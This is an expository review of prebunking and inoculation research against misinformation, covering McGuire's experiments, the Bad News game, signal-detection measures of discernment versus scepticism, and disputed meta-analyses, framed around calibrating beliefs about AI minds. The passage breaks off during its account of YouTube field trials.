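# Can prebunking interventions calibrate public beliefs about AI capabilities and minds?

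## What prebunking is, and how to tell better judgement from general distrust

Prebunking means warning people about a misleading claim or technique, and rebutting it, before they encounter it. The name comes from debunking, which means correcting a falsehood that people have already heard. Psychologists have delivered prebunking through short texts, ninety-second videos and online games, mostly to counter false news about politics, climate and health.

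Beliefs about artificial intelligence (AI) are a harder case. People can credit an AI system with abilities, aims or feelings that it lacks, and they can also deny it ones that it has, so a warning that corrects one error may well worsen the other. Researchers therefore need a measure that separates better judgement from general distrust, because prebunking could make people more doubtful without making them better judges. Few researchers have tested prebunking on beliefs about AI minds. Almost all the evidence on the method comes from experiments on persuasion and news, the oldest of which concern tooth-brushing and visits to the doctor.

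### Inoculation, from health truisms to techniques

Most prebunking draws on inoculation theory, which holds that a weakened, refuted example of an argument builds resistance to stronger versions of it. The psychologist William McGuire proposed the theory at the start of the 1960s, comparing some beliefs to a person raised in a germ-free room, who seems healthy but falls ill at the first infection. McGuire thought these beliefs were vulnerable because people avoid arguments against what they believe. For example, hardly anyone had heard a case against brushing their teeth, so people held the belief with great confidence but couldn't defend it when someone attacked it. McGuire expected a mild attack, together with its refutation, to show people that the belief needed defending and give them arguments for defending it.

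McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested the idea on 168 students at the University of Illinois, using four "truisms" about health, such as that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. For some beliefs, a student read a supportive defence of about 600 words, which gave two reasons in favour. For others, the student read a refutational defence, which raised two objections to the belief and refuted them. One version answered the objections that yearly check-ups would swamp medical facilities and hinder specialisation. A strong attack of the same length followed, using either the objections the student had just seen refuted or two new ones, for instance that check-ups cause hypochondria.

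Belief averaged 12.44 on a 15-point scale among students who had read neither a defence nor an attack. An attack alone lowered it to 9.94. A refutation read beforehand gave almost full protection against the objections it had refuted (12.16) but none against new ones (9.96). Reasons in favour of the belief, read on their own, raised it more than any other treatment before the attack, but afterwards it was 10.54, hardly better than with no defence. Only the two defences together gave fair protection against new objections, with belief at about 11.2.

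Inoculation in this experiment worked only against the arguments named in the defence. Two earlier experiments had found broader protection, and McGuire suspected that timing explained the difference. In those experiments, two days or a week had passed between defence and attack, long enough for people to look for reasons of their own. In the Illinois session, everything happened within two hours.

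The basic effect has held up. In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated the first inoculation experiment, by McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis, with 679 students at Dutch universities. The attack on the students' beliefs came two to seven days after the defence. Belief fell by 2.22 points among students who had read no defence, by 2.40 among those who had read supporting reasons, and by 1.40 among those who had been inoculated by reading refuted objections. Inoculation prevented a little over a third of the loss. For one of the two beliefs, about the benefits of antibiotics, inoculated students did not do reliably better than those who had read no defence.

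All these experimenters measured resistance, meaning how far a belief stayed where it was, and not whether the belief was true. McGuire told the students afterwards that the messages were propaganda, written with no necessary regard for the evidence, and a text that protected a false belief would have scored just as well. A belief can also stop being a truism. When Fransen and colleagues tested McGuire's old health beliefs on present-day students, none reached the level of agreement that had once qualified them. Anyone who applies inoculation to a subject where the public may already be wrong has to add a test of correctness, which the original theory lacked.

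Current versions keep McGuire's ingredients and make the warning more explicit. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) describes two components. The first is a forewarning, which makes people feel that someone is about to try to influence their attitudes, and the second is a small dose of the misleading material along with its refutation.

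Prebunking happens before people meet a false claim, and debunking happens after. The case for prebunking is that fact-checks do not reach everyone who saw the falsehood, and people often go on relying on a claim after accepting that it was wrong, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. The evidence that prebunking works better is mixed, however. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, cite some experiments in which debunking did more to help people tell true from false, and others in which prebunking did. In McGuire's data, a defence given after the attack repaired belief about as well as an earlier one protected it. The distinction is also less clear in practice, because researchers now offer inoculation to people who have already met the falsehood, on the model of therapeutic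 vaccines. Most people would presumably be in that position with AI, since anyone who has watched a film about a thinking robot has met some claims about machine minds.

A prebunk can target a particular claim or a general technique. McGuire's all targeted particular claims. This approach requires somebody to foresee each claim and write a rebuttal to it, and the Illinois results give little hope that a rebuttal to one claim will also protect people against another. Roozenbeek and colleagues therefore made five videos, each about a technique that recurs across many falsehoods: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent argument, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. Each video warns viewers, explains what is wrong with the technique and shows it in a harmless, funny example; the one on incoherence borrows from the cartoon series *Family Guy*. For AI, a claim-based prebunk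 might rebut the argument that a chatbot must be afraid because it has written that it is afraid. A technique-based one might explain how advertisers use human names and faces to make software seem like a companion.

Fransen and colleagues object that technique lessons leave out a central part of McGuire's theory, in which the treatment motivated people to look for reasons to hold a particular belief. A lesson on manipulation techniques gives them no new reasons, and someone who notices that a message is manipulative may still be influenced by it. Manipulative messages can also be true. Roozenbeek and colleagues wrote test posts with and without a manipulation technique, and they point out that the manipulative ones were not necessarily false. Learning to spot emotional language is useful, but a claim about AI can be true or false whether or not it is worded emotionally.

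### What a player of Bad News does

Prebunks can also be passive, where people read or watch a refutation someone else has written, or active, where they produce arguments themselves. McGuire expected active prebunks to work better because they take more thought. Roozenbeek and van der Linden worked with the Dutch media platform DROG to build a browser game based on that expectation, which they describe in *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation* (2019). Historical support for the expectation is thin. According to Fransen and colleagues, the writing and reading versions in McGuire's first experiment with Papageorgis gave the same results.

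The game, *Bad News*, takes about fifteen minutes. The player is a producer of fake news who starts out as an anonymous account and tries to build a small fake-news empire. The screen shows short texts, memes and imitation Twitter posts, and the player chooses between responses. Two meters at the side show followers and credibility. Both rise when the player chooses what a real disinformation producer would, and one or the other falls when the player acts like a conscientious journalist or lies too blatantly. The player loses if credibility reaches zero. A player who reaches the end is scored by number of followers.

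The player earns six badges, one for each technique: impersonating people or organisations, stirring emotion, setting groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting critics and trolling. The impersonation badge, for example, covers small username changes that let an impostor pass for somebody famous. The techniques are the weakened dose, and the game's explanations of why they mislead are the refutation. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham report over a million plays. They also describe *Go Viral!*, a related five-minute game about COVID-19 falsehoods that the British Cabinet Office and the World Health Organization have supported.

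To test whether the game worked, Roozenbeek and van der Linden asked players to rate the reliability of a few tweets and headlines before and after playing. Over 14,000 people did both. They were volunteers, three quarters of them men, and there was no comparison group. Players rated the false items as less reliable after the game. This could mean that they had become better at recognising false information, or that fifteen minutes of practising deception had made them suspicious of everything.

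### Two opposite errors about AI

General suspicion is not a safe default with AI, because people can err in either direction. They can credit an AI system with a capability, agency or sentience that it lacks (overattribution), or deny those that it has (underattribution).

Capability is what a system can do, as shown by its performance on tasks. A traveller overattributes capability if they ask a chatbot without an internet connection about this morning's train delays and believe the answer. Someone underattributes it if they insist that no program can translate a letter from Polish, even after seeing a program's accurate translation.

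Agency is the capacity to pursue goals and act on them with some independence. A user who imagines that a chatbot spends the night planning tomorrow's conversation overattributes agency, since the program runs only while it is answering a message. A manager underattributes it if they give an AI agent a goal and access to the company's email but think of it as an advanced search box, when it is already choosing its own steps and writing to customers.

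Sentience is the capacity for felt experience such as pleasure or pain. A driver who believes that ignoring the satnav has hurt its feelings is overattributing sentience. If an AI system did feel pain, an owner who dismissed that possibility would be underattributing sentience. The second example is conditional because there is no agreed answer on which AI systems, if any, are sentient.

People can be right about one of these properties and wrong about another. For example, someone may correctly believe that a satnav feels nothing, but wrongly conclude that it can't find a faster road than a taxi driver. A prebunk that uses a phrase such as "it is only a machine" can encourage this mistake.

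### Signal detection theory, with a true claim as the signal

Signal detection theory is the tool for telling judgement from distrust. Stafford traces it, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, to studies of radar operators in the Second World War, who had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or static. An operator who reported every blip would never miss an aircraft but would constantly raise false alarms, while one who reported almost nothing would raise few false alarms but miss bombers. How readily operators report blips is separate from how well they can tell aircraft from static. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues applied the same reasoning to news in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*.

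People read a mixture of true and false claims and accept or reject each one. True claims are the signal. The hit rate, H, is the share of true claims they accept. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of false claims they accept. Rejecting a true claim is a miss.

The theory assumes that every claim seems more or less plausible to a reader, who accepts those above a certain threshold. True claims seem more plausible on average, but some false claims seem more plausible than some true ones. The two groups can be drawn as overlapping bell curves of equal width along a line of plausibility, with false claims on the left and true claims on the right. Discernment is the distance between the peaks, and response bias is where the reader puts the threshold. A strict reader sets it far to the right and accepts few claims of either kind.

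To get from percentages to distances one needs the function z, which turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1 and 16% about −1. The two measures are then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

If the peak for false claims is at 0, the peak for true claims is at d′ and the threshold is at k, then the share of false claims beyond the threshold gives z(F) = −k, and the share of true claims beyond it gives z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) cancels k and leaves d′, the distance between the peaks. Averaging the two and changing the sign gives c = k − d′/2, the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the peaks. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example in which the peaks are 2 apart and the threshold is at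 0.5. The hit rate is then 93%, the false-alarm rate is 31% and c is −0.5, which indicates a tendency to say yes.

A d′ of 0 means that people cannot tell true from false, and a higher d′ means they do so better. A c of 0 means they lean neither way, a negative c means they lean towards accepting items, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting them, so a higher c means more scepticism. Some writers, including Stafford, treat the false item as the signal instead of the true one. This reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged, so the convention each paper uses is worth checking before comparing their results.

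Suppose a group accepts 70% of true claims and 40% of false ones. After a prebunking exercise, it accepts only 26% of the false claims. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many of the true claims it still accepts.

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | False claims rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70% | 40% | 60% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Outcome A | 55% | 26% | 74% | 0.77 | 0.26 |
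| Outcome B | 70% | 26% | 74% | 1.17 | 0.06 |

For the first row, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.40) is −0.25. Their difference, d′, is 0.78 when calculated from the unrounded values, and minus half their sum, c, is −0.14. Outcome A is blanket cynicism. The group rejects more false claims but also more true ones, d′ barely changes, and on a test with equal numbers of true and false claims the group would still get about 65% right. In Outcome B the group still accepts the true claims but rejects more false ones, and its score on the same test would rise to 72%. Its c also rises, though less than in Outcome A. A rise in c therefore doesn't prove cynicism by itself and has to be interpreted together with d′.

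The share of falsehoods that people reject rises from 60% to 74% in both outcomes. A researcher who reports only that share cannot tell outcome A from outcome B, however many people took part. A control group does not help either, because it shows only that the exercise caused the change.

This has happened in practice. Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, compared players of *Bad News* with players of *Tetris*. The experiment was in most ways better than the original, with random assignment and 18 false posts instead of a handful. The *Bad News* players lowered their reliability ratings of those posts by 0.45 points on a seven-point scale, and the *Tetris* players lowered theirs by 0.09. The materials also included three true posts, but the published results cover only the false ones. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad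 News Game*, repeated the comparison with eight true posts and included them in the results. Belief in true and false posts fell by nearly the same amount, which is Outcome A. Researchers disagree about whether games of this kind usually produce this outcome.

The true items also have to be ones that a more distrustful player might doubt. The first *Bad News* survey had two true items, and one was a tweet stating that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border. In early 2018, a player who had grown suspicious of all newspapers could still have rated that tweet as reliable. And with two true items, a player who accepts or rejects each can only have a hit rate of 0, 50 or 100%. At 0 or 100%, d′ becomes infinite unless the researcher applies a correction.

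Many experimenters ask for ratings instead of a yes or no, because ratings carry more information. On a seven-point scale, the researcher can count every claim rated 2 or higher as accepted, then every claim rated 3 or higher, and so on up to 7. Each cut-off gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and plotting the six hit rates against their false-alarm rates traces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Guessing gives a straight diagonal. Better discernment bends the curve towards the corner where people accept every truth and no falsehood, while a change in bias only slides the points along the curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim seems more plausible than a randomly chosen false one, and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect performance. If the bell curves are equally wide, the area is 0.71 both at the start and in Outcome A,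 and 0.80 in Outcome B.

Stanislaw and Todorov warn that if the two curves differ in width, d′ shifts with bias even when the overlap stays the same, and that yes-or-no answers can't show whether the widths differ. The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on equal widths, which is why it is worth the extra work. Neither method shows why people score as more sceptical, though. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham note that they may now demand more of a claim, or that every claim may now seem a little less plausible to them.

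How these terms map onto the two errors about AI depends on how a claim is worded. When a claim credits a system with something ("this program can translate Polish"), wrongly accepting it is overattribution and wrongly rejecting it is underattribution. An exercise that produced Outcome A on such claims would reduce one error while increasing the other. When the claim is a denial ("no program can translate Polish"), wrongly accepting it is underattribution and wrongly rejecting it is overattribution, so a person who believes every dismissive remark about AI counts as credulous. Cynics would do well on a test made up only of boasts about AI, so the test also needs denials, and some claims of each kind must be true. It also needs an answer key, which for many capabilities can be made by giving the system the task. Nobody has an answer key for sentience, so a hit rate can't be computed for claims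 about it.

### Being right and knowing how sure to be

Discernment is how well people tell true claims from false ones, and calibration is how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. Suppose a reader judges 100 claims, half of them true, and gets 65 right while feeling 65% sure on average. The reader's average confidence matches their accuracy. If the reader gets 72 right after a prebunking exercise but now feels 90% sure, discernment has improved, but calibration has worsened by 18 points. Calibration can also improve without discernment, as when someone gets 65 right both before and after but their average confidence falls from 90% to 65%. Because overconfidence on some claims can offset underconfidence on others in the average, a stricter check groups answers by confidence. Of all the claims a person judged with 90% confidence, they should have judged nine in ten correctly.

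Inoculation researchers do measure confidence, usually treating an increase as a benefit in itself. Basol and colleagues found that it rose by 0.22 points on a seven-point scale among *Bad News* players and fell slightly among *Tetris* players. They were reassured that only people who had changed their ratings in the right direction gained confidence. But every post they analysed was false, so the right direction was always down, and a player who had begun to doubt everything would also have lowered their ratings. Nor can a scale from "not at all" to "very" confident be compared with a percentage of correct answers. People who watched the video on incoherent argument became much better at recognising it, by 0.62 standard deviations, but were no more confident than people who had watched an unrelated film.

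## Pooled experiments on news: discernment or distrust?

Most people start out believing too little of the news, so more scepticism is not an improvement in itself. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true news and of false news that fact-checkers had refuted. People told the two apart well, rating true news 1.12 standard deviations higher, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. The first result is much more consistent than the second. *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, a 2025 set of slides by Pfänder and Altay, breaks the data into 303 comparisons. People rated true news as more accurate in 298 of them, and made more errors on true news than on false news in 203.

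An exercise that only raised c would therefore worsen the average reader's existing bias. The size of that bias depends partly on which headlines researchers choose, since an obscure true story is easier to doubt than a famous one. That choice also matters a great deal in the dispute over prebunking.

### A second look at Bad News and Go Viral!

The dispute began when Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed data from studies of the inoculation games. In March 2022 they searched for studies in which players had rated both true and false items and for which they could get the raw ratings. Five of the 41 candidates qualified, one on *Go Viral!* and four on *Bad News*. Proponents of inoculation had run all five studies and compared average ratings. In two of the papers, they had left the true items out of the main analysis.

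For discernment, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated each player's area under the ROC curve (AUC). For response bias they used a measure called B″D, which doesn't assume bell curves:

B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF]

The first product is large when a player rejects most items, and HF is large when a player accepts most of them. B″D therefore runs from −1 for someone who accepts everything to 1 for someone who rejects everything, so a higher value means more scepticism, as with c. A group that accepts 70% of true claims and 40% of false ones has a B″D of −0.22. If blanket cynicism lowers those rates to 55% and 26%, B″D rises to 0.40. If better discernment lowers only the acceptance of false claims, to 26%, B″D rises to 0.10.

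The table gives the averages before and after each game. Where players took several later tests, "after" is the average of them all.

| Game and test | People | AUC before | AUC after | B″D before | B″D after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, first online survey | 13,564 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, random assignment | 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| *Tetris*, same experiment | 102 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
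| *Bad News*, second online survey, item set A | 480 (both sets) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| *Bad News*, second online survey, item set B | 480 (both sets) | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| *Bad News*, tests over 13 weeks | 58 | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
| *Bad News*, tests over 9 weeks | 54 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| *Go Viral!*, online survey | 1,771 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| *Go Viral!*, random assignment | 151 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

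The inoculation games made players reliably stricter in every comparison except the one with item set B. Discernment rose reliably in only three of the eight comparisons: the first *Bad News* survey and the two *Go Viral!* studies. The gain in the *Go Viral!* survey was tiny. In the experiment, discernment did not change immediately after the game but rose a week later, when players rated a new set of posts. *Tetris* players also improved on the new posts, so those posts were probably easier.

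Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute the gain in the first *Bad News* survey to its true items, on Trump's border wall and the date of Brexit, which were too well known to doubt. Before the game, players rated these 6.10 out of 7 on average and the false items, which the researchers had invented, 2.61. The later experiment with random assignment used more evenly matched posts, such as a true one reporting that television ratings for the Super Bowl had hit a ten-year low and a false one announcing that a salary dispute would delay *Game of Thrones*. True posts started at 4.57 and false ones at 3.23. After the game, players trusted both kinds less, and discernment did not reliably improve. Results from the second survey's two item sets fit this explanation. The game made players stricter on set A, where true and false items started 1.77 points apart, but not on set B, where they started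 2.48 points apart.

The title of the reanalysis states that the games "do not improve discrimination", which is a stronger claim than these numbers support. A non-significant result from 54 or 96 players is weak evidence of no gain, especially when each player's hit rate depends on three true posts. In all eight comparisons, the AUC was as high or higher after the game than before it, with an average gain of 0.02, while the five control groups averaged almost no change. At this level of performance, a gain of 0.02 corresponds to about 0.1 in d′. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also calculated Bayes factors, which weigh the evidence for a change against the evidence for none. Five of the eight favoured no change, but samples this small can't rule out a gain of 0.02.

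Researchers outside the original group have since tested *Bad News*. Graham and colleagues plotted ROC curves for their own participants, 353 Canadian undergraduates, and again found stricter judgement with little or no gain in discernment. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, retested the most favourable result so far, a rise in discernment of 0.45 standard deviations among 1,002 adults recruited at Indian universities. Everyone in that earlier experiment had rated one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. The AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. B″D went from 0.05 to 0.09, a difference that could easily be chance, so this experiment showed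 neither better discernment nor a clear shift towards cynicism. It was large enough to detect a gain of 0.3 standard deviations but not one of 0.1.

Seabrooke and colleagues also list fourteen earlier experiments with ROC results. In ten of the twelve with bias figures, players became stricter in at least one group or on one set of items. Six experiments showed a reliable gain in discernment in at least one comparison. Apart from the Indian study, those gains were all below 0.2 standard deviations, and one appeared only among players who had done feedback exercises after the game.

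### Two larger pools with opposite answers

Proponents of inoculation answered the reanalysis with a much larger one. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) pooled 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants. They used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates an effect for each experiment and pulls the noisiest estimates towards the average. Both games and videos consistently improved participants' ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical or more credulous overall. On the ROC plot, as Stafford describes it, the curve for inoculated participants lies above the control curve along its whole length. The plot treats false items as the signal, but the finding of no change in bias would be the same if true items were the signal.

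*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* reaches the opposite conclusion. It is a network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments at once by linking each to a shared control condition. It draws on individual answers from 30 experiments with 30,530 people. "Prebunking" here includes not only inoculation but also media literacy lessons, reminders to think about accuracy, financial incentives, and an exercise in which people write letters to elders.

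The table shows the main estimates from the supplement to the network meta-analysis. Each estimate is relative to no treatment, with its credible interval in brackets. A positive change in c means stricter judgement. The last two columns convert each estimate into percentages for a group that would otherwise accept 70% of true claims and 40% of false ones.

| Treatment | People treated | Change in d′ | Change in c | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
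|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | 729 | 0.00 (−0.13 to 0.14) | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.21) | 66% | 36% |
| Media literacy | 5,015 | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.16) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.16) | 68% | 35% |
| Letters to elders | 1,458 | 0.05 (−0.09 to 0.20) | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 67% | 35% |
| Accuracy reminders | 1,150 | 0.04 (−0.10 to 0.20) | 0.00 (−0.09 to 0.09) | 71% | 39% |
| Financial incentives | 1,246 | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05) | 74% | 37% |

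The inoculated group's acceptance rate is about four percentage points lower for both true and false claims. On a test with equal numbers of each, the losses and gains cancel out, but Seabrooke and colleagues point out that most people see more true news than false in daily life. If 950 of the next 1,000 stories someone reads are true, the same shift would make them reject about 35 more true stories and 2 more false ones.

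Only the financial incentives reliably improved discernment, and they did so without making people stricter. Participants learn nothing about headlines from being paid, so some must have been able to judge them better than they usually bothered to. The result for media literacy is less clear than the conclusion of "no improvement" suggests, because the interval for d′ barely includes zero.

### Why the pools disagree

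The network meta-analysis includes 30,530 people, but it has much less evidence on inoculation than that total suggests. Its main comparison covers 19,260 people, of whom only 729 were inoculated. An extended analysis, which adds tests at other times, includes 2,711 inoculated people, plus 1,466 who received inoculation with feedback. By contrast, every experiment in Simchon and colleagues' pool concerned inoculation. With its smaller pool of inoculated people, the network meta-analysis gives an interval for d′ that runs up to 0.14, so it can't exclude the possible gain of about 0.1 in the game experiments. The two analyses contradict each other more directly on bias, where one shows a small rise in scepticism and the other shows none.

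They also differ in who ran the experiments. Stafford notes that Simchon and colleagues pooled only their own research group's studies. This made the raw data easy to obtain, and they preregistered the analysis and published their data and code. But if the group's 33 experiments share a flaw, the pooled result will have it too. For example, the false items might carry clear but unrealistic signs of falsehood. Participants could learn to spot those signs without getting any better at judging ordinary news. Stafford doesn't claim to know of such a flaw, and the new analysis moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works.

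The materials give some grounds for this worry. In the *Bad News* experiments, researchers usually took the true posts from real news but wrote the false ones themselves, at least one for each technique the game teaches. A player who has just learned to recognise a conspiracy theory then sees a post written to be one. The group's best-known video experiments raise a related problem, because they tested whether viewers could tell manipulative posts from neutral ones rather than true posts from false ones.

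The analysts also differed in how they turned ratings into yes-or-no answers. The network meta-analysis treated a rating at the exact midpoint of a scale as missing and excluded participants with missing values, losing 28% of participants overall. Most of the game studies used a seven-point scale, so if a game moves someone's rating of a true post from 5 to 4, that answer is dropped instead of counting as a loss of belief. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's ROC curves keep every rating. The network meta-analysis did include a repeat analysis of 12,331 people from experiments whose scales had no midpoint, but that check contained no inoculation groups.

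Part of the rise in scepticism might come from the design of the experiments. A consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, mentions this possibility for studies with more false items than true ones. Someone who has just read 18 false posts and 3 true ones has good reason to become stricter. But this imbalance can't explain the whole rise. *Tetris* players rated the same 21 posts twice, and their ratings hardly changed. The *Go Viral!* studies used equal numbers of true and false posts, and players still became stricter.

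An earlier meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), combined 42 studies with 42,530 participants and concluded that inoculation improves discernment. Only 12 of the 42 studies reported how well people discerned credible from false information, and 35 measured effects immediately. Seabrooke and colleagues compared the studies that this meta-analysis shares with the 2023 reanalysis of the games. In those studies, Lu and colleagues had also found that inoculation mostly made real news seem less credible. Their more favourable overall result may therefore come from the other interventions in their pool, which were not all games.

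A pool of experiments assembled by researchers outside the dispute would help. Pfänder and Altay have registered a plan to build one, *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), with changes in d′ and c as the two outcomes. According to their slides, by June 2025 they had data from 13 experiments on measures such as warning labels and media literacy lessons, but none on inoculation. They concluded that it was not yet clear whether such measures help people tell true news from false or just make them more sceptical.

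Most of these results would fit if the interventions slightly improved discernment and the games also slightly increased scepticism. A gain in discernment that small would usually go undetected in a single experiment with a hundred players but would show up in a pool of 37,000 people. The increase in scepticism would appear mainly where the true items are obscure enough to doubt. Simchon and colleagues' finding of no added bias is the hardest to reconcile with this account, and will remain so until other groups' experiments are pooled on a similar scale.

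### Warnings, videos and climate claims

Evidence on related methods gives more reason to worry about distrust. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three lowered belief in accurate information as well as false information. Stafford cites the paper as an independent demonstration that inoculation makes people more sceptical without making them more discerning. The results support the general concern and are consistent with the network meta-analysis on media literacy, but they don't settle the argument about inoculation, because the study didn't test it.

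A warning alone can have the same effect. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe an experiment by Clayton and colleagues (2020) in which a general warning about misleading information on social media reduced belief in both true and false headlines. Inoculation starts with a similar forewarning, so any improvement in discernment probably comes from the refutation that follows.

Results for videos vary with the lesson and its length. Biddlestone and colleagues (2025) tested three videos about logical fallacies. Only one improved discernment, and another seemed to make viewers more distrustful. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* reports better results for three fifty-second videos, on scapegoating, taking things out of context and discrediting opponents. All three helped viewers tell manipulative content from other content. When the researchers cut the videos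 to twenty seconds, that benefit mostly disappeared, although viewers still became better at naming the technique. Like the group's earlier video studies, this one tested whether viewers could recognise manipulation, not whether they could tell true claims from false ones.

*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* has the most informative design of these experiments. Participants judged four kinds of statement: true and false ones that supported climate action, and true and false ones that favoured delay. This lets the researchers distinguish people who have learned to reject falsehoods from people who have learned to reject one side. An inoculation about accuracy made participants better at judging the false statements that favoured delay, by 0.11 standard deviations. Their judgement of the other three kinds, including true statements that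 favoured delay, stayed the same within the margins the researchers tested. The effect is small and comes from an exploratory analysis, but it is the kind of improvement a prebunk should produce. A test on claims about AI would need the same mixture of items.

### Does misinformation have surface signs?

An objection to the idea of a general vaccine underlies the argument about statistics. Antibodies work because they can recognise proteins that a virus carries, and false claims may have no equivalent. Stafford points readers to Dan Williams's essay *Misinformation is not a virus, and you cannot be vaccinated against it*. If accurate reports also appeal to emotion, quote authorities and blame particular groups, people who learn to distrust those features will reject true claims along with false ones. Better teaching would not prevent this blanket cynicism, because the content of the lesson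 would cause it.

Seabrooke and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why *Bad News* doesn't improve discernment. First, players earn a badge for polarisation, but an analysis of COVID-19 coverage found that reputable newspapers were highly polarised too. Second, the game spends little time on what true news looks like, although telling true news from false requires knowing what both look like. Third, it teaches explicit rules, whereas people in an earlier experiment judged headlines better than chance while reporting that they were mostly guessing or relying on intuition. Practice on many examples, with feedback on each, might therefore work better than a list of techniques.

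The simplest reply is that techniques only have to be more common in false claims than in true ones to be useful signs. If they carried no information, inoculated people in Simchon and colleagues' 33 experiments could not have become better at telling reliable from unreliable news. But this reply depends on realistic test items, because posts that researchers wrote to illustrate a technique will show it far more often than real falsehoods do.

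Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, studied real falsehoods instead, using a language model and two human coders to identify the persuasion strategies in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined, in 51 languages. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. This shows that the strategies are common in misinformation, but not that they are rare in accurate news. If 60% of accurate claims also appealed to authority, noticing such an appeal would multiply the odds that a claim was false by only 65/60, or about 1.08. A combination of conspiracy theory, fear and fabrication looks more distinctive, and its parts occurred together more often than expected in each of the 15 most common languages. But readers can notice only the conspiracy theory and the fear, because a claim's wording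 doesn't reveal that its facts were made up.

Guo and colleagues address this objection in the training itself. Their full briefing describes the strategies and adds a reminder that using one doesn't make a claim false. They first tested it on language models playing American adults. One of these, Gemini 2.5 Flash, became worse at telling true claims from false ones when it received the strategies without the reminder. The gap between its average belief ratings for true and false claims, on a seven-point scale, shrank from 0.88 to 0.44 because its ratings of true claims fell. With the reminder, the gap grew to 1.96. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, improved even without the reminder, so leaving it out doesn't always do harm. The Gemini result is a clear example of knowledge about techniques turning into cynicism, but neither result shows how people would react.

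The effects were much smaller among 749 American adults. The full briefing widened the gap between belief in true and false claims by 0.23 points on average, which could be chance. The gain was 0.42 points (interval 0.03 to 0.80) for claims on topics that participants found unfamiliar, and 0.04 for familiar ones. Belief in true claims was almost identical under all the briefings, at 5.08 or 5.09, so the briefing did not make people cynical, though it may not have taught them much. Seabrooke and colleagues argue that a difference between average ratings can mix discernment with bias. The AUC, which avoids that problem, rose from 0.76 to 0.80, a gain that only just reached statistical significance.

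## Field trials and follow-ups: does the effect last and reach real settings?

Most of the pooled experiments tested people shortly after the lesson, on posts that researchers had picked or written. In real settings, people can skip the lesson, nobody asks them to judge anything, and they may not see the misleading claim until weeks later. The technique videos of Roozenbeek and colleagues are the best way to see how much these differences matter, because researchers have tested one of them, on emotional language, in the laboratory, on YouTube, in a simulated news feed and on Twitter.

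### From the laboratory to YouTube

In six laboratory experiments, 6,464 Americans watched one of the ninety-second videos or a video about freezer burn, then rated ten invented posts. Each post appeared at random in a manipulative or a neutral version. Viewers of the five videos became better at recognising the technique, with gains ranging from 0.28 standard deviations (scapegoating) to 0.68 (false dichotomies). The gains were smaller in judging which posts to trust (0.10 to 0.32) and deciding which to share (0.10 to 0.22).

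Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran the videos on emotional language and false dichotomies as YouTube ads for American users who had recently watched political or news videos. Over 15 days, the ads were shown to about 5.4 million people, of whom 967,347 watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, a random 30% of these viewers saw one optional question asking which manipulation technique, if any, a headline contained. According to one headline, caffeine either keeps you awake for four hours or does nothing.

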